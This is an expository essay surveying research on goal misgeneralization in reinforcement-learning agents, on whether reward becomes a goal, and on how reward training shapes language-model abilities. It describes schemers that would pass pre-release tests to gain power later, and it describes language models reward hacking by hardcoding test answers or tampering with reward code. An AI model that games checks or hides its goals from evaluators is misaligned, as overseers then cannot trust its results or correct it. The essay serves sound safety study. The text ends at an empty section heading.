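Reward depends on what an agent does, so two agents that choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every training situation earn the same average reward, whatever their goals are. This holds even if they would act quite differently in situations that training leaves out.

Shah and colleagues give an example that one can check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by looking for weights that reproduce the choices she has made before. It multiplies a flight's price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night by their weights, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. Alice's real preferences correspond to weights of −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to settle on +1, −5 and +2. Here is one of Alice's two past choices:

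| Flight | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights score the non-stop flight higher, and both also match Alice's other past choice. Suppose she now has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 9. Alice would take the day flight (which scores −4 against −12 under her weights), but the assistant would book the night flight (11 against 4 under its weights). It has learned to prefer expensive night flights even though it matches both of her past choices.

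### Fodor's objection to natural selection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point about evolution but drew a much stronger conclusion, most fully in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped, so the survivors had both traits. Biologists say that natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping and that the noise was a side effect. Fodor objected that this is a claim about animals that never existed, such as one whose heart pumps silently. A human breeder can think about such animals, but natural selection has no mind and acts only on animals that exist. He concluded that selection cannot by itself distinguish traits that always occur together, and so cannot explain why animals have the traits they do.

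The usual reply is that the two traits have different effects even if they never occur separately. The heart's pumping keeps an animal alive and its thumping does not, so a silent pump would have served just as well. The philosopher Elliott Sober had already illustrated the distinction in 1984 with a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls are all green, so shaking the toy selects green balls. But it selects them for their size, because colour has no effect on whether a ball fits through a hole.

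The reply seems right about causes, but it helps less when training an agent. The balls at the bottom of Sober's toy are green, even though the toy sorts them by size. Similarly, if a game gives reward for touching a coin, training selects agents for getting coins, but the resulting agent may still head for wherever the coins used to be. Knowing what triggers the reward doesn't settle which goal the agent acquired. The reply does suggest a way to find out, which is to put the agent in a situation that never came up in training and see what it does.

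### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent, a neural network that sees only the screen, could not succeed by memorising a few of them. But in the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

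When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. It sometimes touched the coin by accident, so testing whether the coin affected its behavior at all requires a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues trained their own agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and getting unstuck. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random starts, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

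Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in a small share of the levels. Even a 2% share made the agents far more likely to go for the coin in the test. In those levels, an agent that simply runs right will often miss the coin, so the two goals no longer earn the same reward. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of each level during training. Their agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

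In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around that corner. These agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large, even though going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese. So an unintended goal can survive training even if it earns somewhat less reward than the intended one.

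In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its rewards had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from its inductive biases.

Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest gives a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. One possible explanation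 is that an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests, which makes "get keys" an easier goal to learn.

One experiment suggests that a single system can acquire several goals. The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. The critic's estimate of future reward rose sharply near the end of a level, with no noticeable difference whether or not a coin was in view. In some levels, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The trainers had rewarded getting the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

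Researchers can also check whether such an agent has a goal at all or is just malfunctioning. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path through a small grid came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a mechanism with no goal. The probability was over 0.999 for a policy that went to where its target used to be, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

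### The agent that followed its guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce unintended goals. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) provides a better example of a goal that arose by accident. The project's aim was to train an agent that could pick up new behaviour by watching others. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changes each episode. It gets a positive reward for the correct next sphere and a negative one for any other. In training, a partner that knew the right order was sometimes there to follow, and sometimes disappeared partway through. Through reward, the agent learned to follow the partner's example and to repeat the route from memory long after the partner had gone.

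Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and did far worse than it would have by acting at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong.

The agent observed the negative rewards during the test, but they changed none of the network's weights. It could have used them if it had learned that a bad reward means the partner is wrong, but in training the partner was always right. Whenever the partner was there, following it earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order.

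The agent's design probably made following even more likely. Part of its training was to predict where its partner was, which trained the network to keep track of the partner, although the agent received no reward for following. The proposed remedy was to train the agent with a wider range of partners, including some not worth following.

The result was so bad because the agent was competent. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible, which would usually earn a reward of about 0 or 1. With the anti-expert, it navigated well and collected one penalty after another. But Shah and colleagues warn that they deliberately designed many of their other examples, so the collection is weak evidence of how often unintended goals arise in practice.

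### Predicting the goal from the training

Researchers have since tried to prevent these results, and more recently to predict them. Armstrong and colleagues showed an algorithm 50 *CoinRun* levels with the coin moved, without giving it any rewards there. It made two guesses about what training had rewarded, either getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a picture illustrating each guess and picked the coin. After more training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of both guesses, with no help from a person, got it in 65.42%. These figures are hard to check because the company that owns the algorithm has not published it.

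*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst *regret* across levels instead of maximising its average reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is worth 1, it lies in an unusual place in 2% of levels, and an agent that always runs right touches it by accident in half of those. That agent's average reward is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, while an agent that goes for the coin gets 1, so a method that maximises average reward has only 0.01 left to gain. The first agent's regret is 0 in the ordinary levels and 0.5 on average in the unusual ones, so a method that minimises the worst regret concentrates on the levels where the two goals differ.

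The paper proves that an agent can acquire an unintended goal if training nearly maximises average reward, but not if it nearly minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the theory describes. They also need the unusual levels to be available. If the coin is in its usual place in every level that the designers can generate, running right has no regret.

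*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic study so far. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them to find a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it went to first. Some of the objects had colours and shapes that the agents had not seen in training.

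Agents chose fairly consistently when given unfamiliar pairs of objects. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the other pairs. Their predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The scores also reflected the agent's history. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, even when they had nothing to do with the second object. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the second object's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

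Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, partly inspired by research on how animals learn associations. Each feature has a weight, and an object's value *v* is the sum of its features' weights. If the maze contains only one object, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Training on an object raises the weights of its features until its value reaches a fixed level. In the following simplified version, that level is 4 and the model learns all features equally fast.

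| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross | After training on a black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, the black cross already has a value of 2 because of its shape. Training adds only the missing 2, which black and cross share equally. Black therefore ends up with half the weight it would have had without the first stage. Red keeps its weight because nothing in the second stage gives the agent a reason to avoid red things.

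In the full model, some features gain weight faster than others, and training on one can affect another. The model has only ten changing numbers per agent, compared with 4.8 million weights in each network. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters but explains only a small part of the differences.

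Brown and Young's agents generally gave more weight to shape than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. Both studies used neural networks in mazes, so the preference evidently depends on details of the network, the training or the particular shapes, and a result from one maze is weak evidence even about another maze. Brown and Young used a single type of network and trained each agent only once.

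### Does reward itself become the goal?

In all these experiments, the unintended goal was something in the game. Some researchers expect that sufficiently capable agents will instead pursue the reward itself, because high reward is the one thing all their successful behavior in training had in common.

Turner (2022) argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. Imagine a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Early in training, the robot acts on something like "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it", and the reward strengthens that. It does not strengthen thoughts about reward, because the robot doesn't have any. By the time the robot is clever enough to understand the button,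 it has learned to put rubbish away. Turner thinks it would then have no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press the button and leave the rubbish where it is.

Training selects agents for getting high reward, but Turner argues that it selects them just as strongly for anything that always goes with high reward. If an agent gets a reward whenever it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He points out that evolution selected our ancestors for having many descendants, yet most people care about other things.

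Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that it tries everything often enough. Turner notes that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. Many people never become addicted to cocaine, however rewarding it might be, because they never try it.

Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but he later said this is not true in general of the methods he had in mind. The update rule changes each weight according to how that change would affect the probability of the rewarded action, so it can also strengthen a connection that played no part in the robot's choice. He now claims that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. That is still enough to support his point about selection, but we can be less sure that training can't strengthen thoughts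 about reward before the robot has them.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, does not go as far as Turner but thinks that reward is a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and agents usually do not observe it while they act. Similarly, he argues, people find it easier to care about their children, whom they can see, than about their genes. It is also unclear what an agent that valued reward would do outside training, where there is none. It might try to get its trainers to add the episode to the training data, but this would be easy to notice. Ngo accepts that a system might eventually learn to value reward, but he thinks it would probably learn other goals first.

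The sphere agent is weak evidence for Ngo's side. It could see its past rewards but kept following its partner, so making reward visible to an agent is not enough to make reward its goal.

In reply to Ngo, another researcher argued that reward is a natural thing for a system to learn about, since many systems have a part whose whole purpose is to predict it. He also questioned whether other goals earn as much reward. When people do the scoring, they sometimes reward work that only looks good. In those cases, an agent that cares about doing the task will earn less than one that cares about what the scorers think. This is a good objection to relying on Turner's red object, because the two goals earn equal reward only if the scoring is always correct. But it does not show that the agent would value the reward number, since the goal "make the scorers think I did well" would earn just as much.

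Varied training provides another argument for reward-seeking. An agent that considers what would earn a high reward can use that approach on every kind of task, while one that learns a separate habit for each kind has to start again with every new one. Turner had conceded that training on both mazes and sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward, since the two have little else in common, but he added that training would select just as strongly for agents that simply did the tasks.

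A mathematical model from March 2026 makes this argument more precise. It assumes that an agent tackles each task in one of two ways. With probability *p* it reasons about how to get reward, which earns *s* on average, and otherwise it relies on habits suited to that task, which earn *h*. Its expected reward is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *h*.

If training follows the gradient of this expression, the push towards reward-seeking (measured on its logit) is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*), and the push towards better habits is proportional to (1 − *p*)*h*(1 − *h*). Suppose reward-seeking works twice as well at first (*s* = 0.6, *h* = 0.3), but the agent tries it only once in a thousand attempts. The push towards reward-seeking is then about 0.0003, while the push towards better habits is about 0.21, or 700 times as strong. The habits will probably come to work as well as reward-seeking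 before it has become common, and from then on it has no advantage.

With 1,000 kinds of task, the pushes towards reward-seeking add up to about 0.3, while each habit still gets only 0.21. This assumes that learning to seek reward on one task carries over completely to the others and that habits do not carry over at all. In the model, reward-seeking wins above a critical number of tasks, and that number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The same pattern appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and in how much they had in common.

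The result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking has an advantage and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as habits do. The model's author presents it as a toy and has not yet tested it on real training runs. In practice, some useful skills, such as arithmetic, carry over between tasks without any thought about reward. The model also lets reward-seeking and habits improve separately, although an agent that thinks about reward still has to be able to do the task. The model does show that the variety of training could determine whether an agent ends up seeking reward or relying on habits, so experiments on a single game provide little evidence about agents trained on thousands of tasks.

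Language models now often exploit flaws in their scoring, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of working them out. Many people took this *reward hacking* as evidence against Turner. He replied that the term covers both finding an unintended way to score well on a task and trying to increase the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the code that calculates it. He had argued only against expecting the second, and he thinks nearly all observed cases are the first. In an experiment that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its own reward, he counts 8 cases of tampering in about 33,000 trials.

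Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. A language model has already read about reward before anyone starts to reward it, so it may already have the thoughts that his robot lacked, and training could strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that reliably chooses reward over the task and tampers with the reward to get it. He also admits that nobody has a good test for the less dramatic kind of reward-seeking, in which an agent does its tasks properly but only for the reward. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may just be using "reward" to mean doing well.

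### Selection pressure and priors

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to fit these positions into one framework. They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the AI that affect what it does, such as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen it. Its final influence also depends on how likely it was to form in the first place, which they call an implicit prior.

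They compare this loosely to Bayesian inference. If one motivation starts with odds of 10 to 1 over another and both lead to the same reward, the odds stay at 10 to 1, just as the five ticks on the linguist's list didn't help a learner work out which rule was right. Moving the coin in 2% of levels changes the odds, because the two motivations then lead to different rewards.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram for an AI that writes code to find out which motivations training favours most. The AI's actions affect how many tests its program passes and how highly another model rates the program. Together, these determine the AI's reward, which determines which patterns still have influence once the AI is deployed. That influence may have further effects, such as giving the AI power. A motivation can be directed at any point on this diagram, and three kinds of motivation do as well as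 possible in training.

The goal of a *fitness-seeker* is reward, or something very close to it, such as keeping its influence. A *schemer* has a later goal that earning reward helps it reach. For example, an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the distant future has a reason to earn high reward now, so that it will be in a position to make paperclips later. The third kind, a *kludge*, has a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and getting high ratings from the model that scores it, which together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

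All three could behave the same way throughout training. Afterwards, a schemer would likely try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term aim. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever its overseers reward, which makes it somewhat easier to control. A kludge might behave much as before or quite differently, depending on what is in it.

The motivation developers want is on this list only if their scoring is perfect. If an AI can sometimes get more reward by ignoring its instructions, following them is not the best policy in training. But Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to find the best policy. Current models miss many ways to cheat that would increase their reward because they never try them, so the priors still matter a great deal.

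The listed priors favour different motivations. There are far more possible long-term aims than forms of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time why reward would serve its aims, which takes longer than seeking reward directly, and acting on habit is faster still. An AI that spent all of training pursuing reward as a means to another goal might lose that goal because it never used it. The intended motivation may also have an advantage if the developers' instructions have made it familiar. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects is, so the framework is more useful for organising the arguments than for settling them.

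Another common prior is simplicity. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an informal post from 2022, suggests that training tends to find the simplest goal that works. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so more combinations of weights produce it and a search is more likely to find one. "Go right" is plausibly simpler than "find the coin and touch it". The post's two contributors had not tested the idea, and it helps little when neither goal is obviously simpler, as with the yellow gem and the red line. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, and Brown and Young later found some evidence that order does matter.

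The behavioural selection model also has difficulty accounting for the order of learning. If an AI is caught trying some trick early in training and loses reward for it, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Its final motivations would then depend on a long series of chance events that a diagram of one typical episode leaves out.

Developers also test an AI before they release it and retrain it if they dislike what they find. They might, for example, offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A fitness-seeker that wants the reward itself would accept, revealing its goal. A schemer that recognised the test would refuse, and so would a fitness-seeker that mainly wants to keep its influence. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers but leave competent schemers and influence-seekers alongside the well-behaved systems.

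In a 2026 clarification, Mallen wrote that the original account had said too little about what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations, and that such reflection might be the main influence on them. He also expects AIs that can remember and communicate over long periods to acquire motivations from one another, as people do from their culture. Reward in training would then be only one influence on an AI's goals, and some of those goals could form after training ended.

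## Language models that learn from examples first and reward second

Today's language models learn from examples and then from reward. In *pretraining*, a network reads an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Later, the network writes its own answers, and its developers score them and train it to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

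Pretraining supplies only positive evidence, meaning examples of what people wrote, with no labels marking the mistakes. Some of the text discusses mistakes, like a grammar guide that warns against "enjoy to sing", but the model learns to predict the guide like any other text. The model can still learn from a form's absence, because making "singing" more likely after "enjoy" leaves less probability for "to".

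Before using reward, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. This step uses the same learning rule as pretraining.

A model can learn from reward only through the answers it writes. In a popular method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and a computer marks each answer 1 or 0. An answer's credit is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's marks. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. For a question that the model gets right once in 1,000 attempts, all eight answers are wrong 99.2% of the time.

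### A prior that came from text

Reinforcement learning relies on pretraining to supply sensible attempts, because a network that wrote random tokens would almost never earn a reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this pretrained prior a "double-edged sword". It helps the model reach rewarded answers but also keeps its attempts close to familiar ones, since strange answers are usually bad and earn low rewards.

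Linguistic nativists think innate structure plays a similar role in children, but in a language model much of the prior comes from earlier data. Someone who observed only the reward stage would see a network learn to solve equations from right-or-wrong marks without trying most of the answers it could have written, and might well conclude that its knowledge of algebra was innate. Premise 5 of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus rules out learning from earlier data as an explanation for children, but the same premise would be false for the language model.

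Pretraining also acts as a soft prior, making some answers extremely unlikely but none impossible, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. How much this matters depends on how far reward can move the model from its pretrained state.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue and colleagues tested whether reward teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

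They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models generally caught up or overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows how a smaller model's results on competition mathematics problems changed as it trained on them.

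| Training steps with reward | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The two columns can move in opposite directions if training on reward makes the model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but also lowers B to 0.1%, because both problems depend on the same weights. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve A at least once both before and after training, but its chance of solving B at least once falls from 92% to 23%.

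On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 at least once and its reward-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version solved only one that the original did not. The original model also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained version wrote, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

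The differences at 256 attempts are often small, and a few favor the reward-trained models. On an easier mathematics test, the original model solved 96.2% of the problems, and all six reward-trained versions solved slightly more, up to 97.4%. So these results are better evidence that reward training added little to the model's abilities than that it removed many of them.

Examples had a larger effect. When developers fine-tuned a model on worked solutions from a much stronger model, it solved more problems no matter how many attempts it was allowed.

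### Lucky answers

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, a reward-trained model with 32 billion parameters solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

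Marking only the final answer can improve the reasoning, because correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Training therefore tends to favour correct reasoning and remove errors such as arithmetic slips.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. The original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems that it rarely solved. On a harder test, they found a valid solution for five of six. These samples are too small to refute Wen and colleagues, whose result relies on a model's judgement of long mathematical arguments. The disagreement shows that whether the original model could already solve a problem depends on what counts as solving it.

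### Agents that search

A model that uses tools can do things that a model answering in one go cannot. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the agent answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. Some questions needed a chain of searches. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the agent has to find out who the director is and then look that person up.

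With 64 attempts at each of 100 chained questions, the original agent solved 77. A version trained with reward solved 81, and one fine-tuned on expert searches for the same training questions solved 73. The reward-trained agent's lead over the original grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics such leads shrink.

The reward-trained agent's lead over the original agent is not very convincing. It solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, but six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, it gained three and lost three, presumably by luck. The evidence for its lead over the agent trained on examples is stronger. It solved nine questions that the other agent missed and missed one that the other solved, and ten coin tosses give a split at least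 that uneven only about 2% of the time.

*KARL* (2026) reports a stronger result for another search agent. After training with reward, its best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in 16. The report presents this as evidence of new abilities, but greater reliability could produce the same result. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it in 16 attempts, so failing all 16 doesn't show that it can't solve the problem. If training with reward raises its success rate to 50%, it has a 75% chance of solving the problem in two attempts.

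Other work from 2026 suggests that much of the gain from reward has more ordinary causes. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Most gains failed this test because the original model had either run out of tokens or already found the answer at least once. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training with reward. The original model had solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format, though 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were scored regardless of format.

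### What reward needs to find

These results look less contradictory given what the model could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes between being able to carry out each step of a task and sometimes producing a complete solution. Reward for a correct result depends directly on the second.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught three small language models each operation separately, until they performed both almost perfectly, and then gave them problems that combined the two. The models solved none of these problems in 9,600 attempts.

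Two of the models remained at zero after 150 rounds of training with reward, while the third rose to 48%. According to its records, the third model had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before training, which was evidently enough for reward to improve it. Examples gave one of the other two models a similar start. After it was shown 100 worked combinations, it solved 6.4% of the problems, and training with reward then raised this to 45%.

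This is the earlier three-action example, now in a real network. It also shows that a test can mislead, because the third model had looked just like the other two on the 9,600 attempts.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining text. They pretrained small networks from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Rewarding the networks for solving problems in this range improved their first attempts but not the share of problems they solved at least once in 128 attempts. Rewarding them for solving slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, also raised that share by up to 42 percentage points on problems beyond the pretraining range.

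Training with reward can therefore gradually extend a model's range beyond its original limit, as long as the model can sometimes solve the next harder problems at each step. Once reward has taught it to solve problems with 12 operations reliably, for example, it is more likely to happen to solve one with 14, and reward can then reinforce that success.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how often a particular kind of story appeared in pretraining. If it never appeared, or made up only 0.1% of the text, reward did not teach the network to solve hard problems with that story. If simple problems with that story made up 1% of the text, the same rewards extended the network's skill to problems with 20 operations.

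Researchers still disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills without any examples of combination. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it could not in algebra problems, although a model that had seen two-part problems learned to handle three to five parts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported the opposite in 2025 for simple functions applied one after another. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned separate mathematical skills well through reward but rarely combined them, and their scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora did find new combinations in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), where models that had to reach a target number by arithmetic learned to build expressions with shapes that had not appeared in training.

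The order of training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained models with reward before they had finished pretraining, and their scores improved whether they had 1 attempt at a problem or 32. When the same models first learned from worked solutions, reward mostly made them more reliable. Nearly all of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones and trained them briefly, so none shows how far months of reward training could take a large model.

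### Staying close to the original

Even when training with reward adds a skill, it tends to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a model with 3 billion parameters new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use, training some versions with reward and others on examples. When the versions were equally good at a new task, those trained on examples had lost much more of their older abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found the same difference. Training on worked mathematics solutions lowered its models' scores on six unrelated tests by an average of 4 to 8 points, while training with reward barely lowered them.

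Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the policy. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy *q* and an original policy *p*, one version is

D(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over possible answers *y*. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart.

They built a simple test in which a network sees a handwritten digit and earns a reward for naming any even digit if the one shown is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose the network sees a 4 and originally answers "4" with probability 0.45, "6" with probability 0.09 and "9" with probability 0.46. Both "4" and "6" earn a reward. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the right ones, the probabilities become 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "6", a KL divergence of 0.62 from the original probabilities.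 Training on examples that always say "6" would produce a divergence of 2.41, although the network's answers would be no more correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, reward training leads to the fully successful policy closest to the original. The main reason is that the model learns from its own attempts. A model trained only to imitate its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. They also worked out which set of examples would change the digit network least, and training on those caused even less forgetting than reward training. Forgetting therefore comes from examples that are unlike what the model would have written, rather than from training on examples in itself. They have not tested this on the largest models.

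Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats as a main reason why reward only reweights familiar behaviour. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the best policy is

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(R(y)/β).

When right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of each right answer relative to each wrong one by exp(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is only 2.7, so an answer that starts at 1 in 1,000 stays rare. With β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and the same answer becomes the usual one. The penalty can't fully explain why models stay close to the starting model, however, because Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and their models still stayed close.

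On either account, if two answers earn the same reward, training on reward doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. For a language model, pretraining and fine-tuning set that ratio, so they supply much of the implicit prior in the behavioural selection model.

Reward can also reinforce a model's errors. Some developers have tried to train models without correct answers by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that such rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it already favored. This helps if its confident answers tend to be right, but entrenches its errors if they tend to be wrong.

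### When the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how models handle a slightly changed task after each kind of training. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model followed directions through a city. It used compass directions such as "north" in training, but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The instructions always stated the current rule. The table gives success rates under the new rules, per game for the cards and per step for the navigation.

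| Task | Before training | After more examples | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may have happened because the model had just been trained to give thousands of answers like "north" and kept giving them when the new instructions asked for "left". It could probably still work out directions.

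The result in the table is best read as a warning about narrow sets of examples, rather than as the general law the paper's title suggests. Such sets can teach a model the particular answers along with the rule that produced them, while reward lets it keep any method that works. But pretraining also consists of examples, and neither kind of later training would have worked without it. Chu and colleagues also had to fine-tune the model on some examples before using reward, because otherwise it did not produce answers in a usable format. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause of the gap in the data and tries to close it by filtering the examples.

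### Cheating that spread

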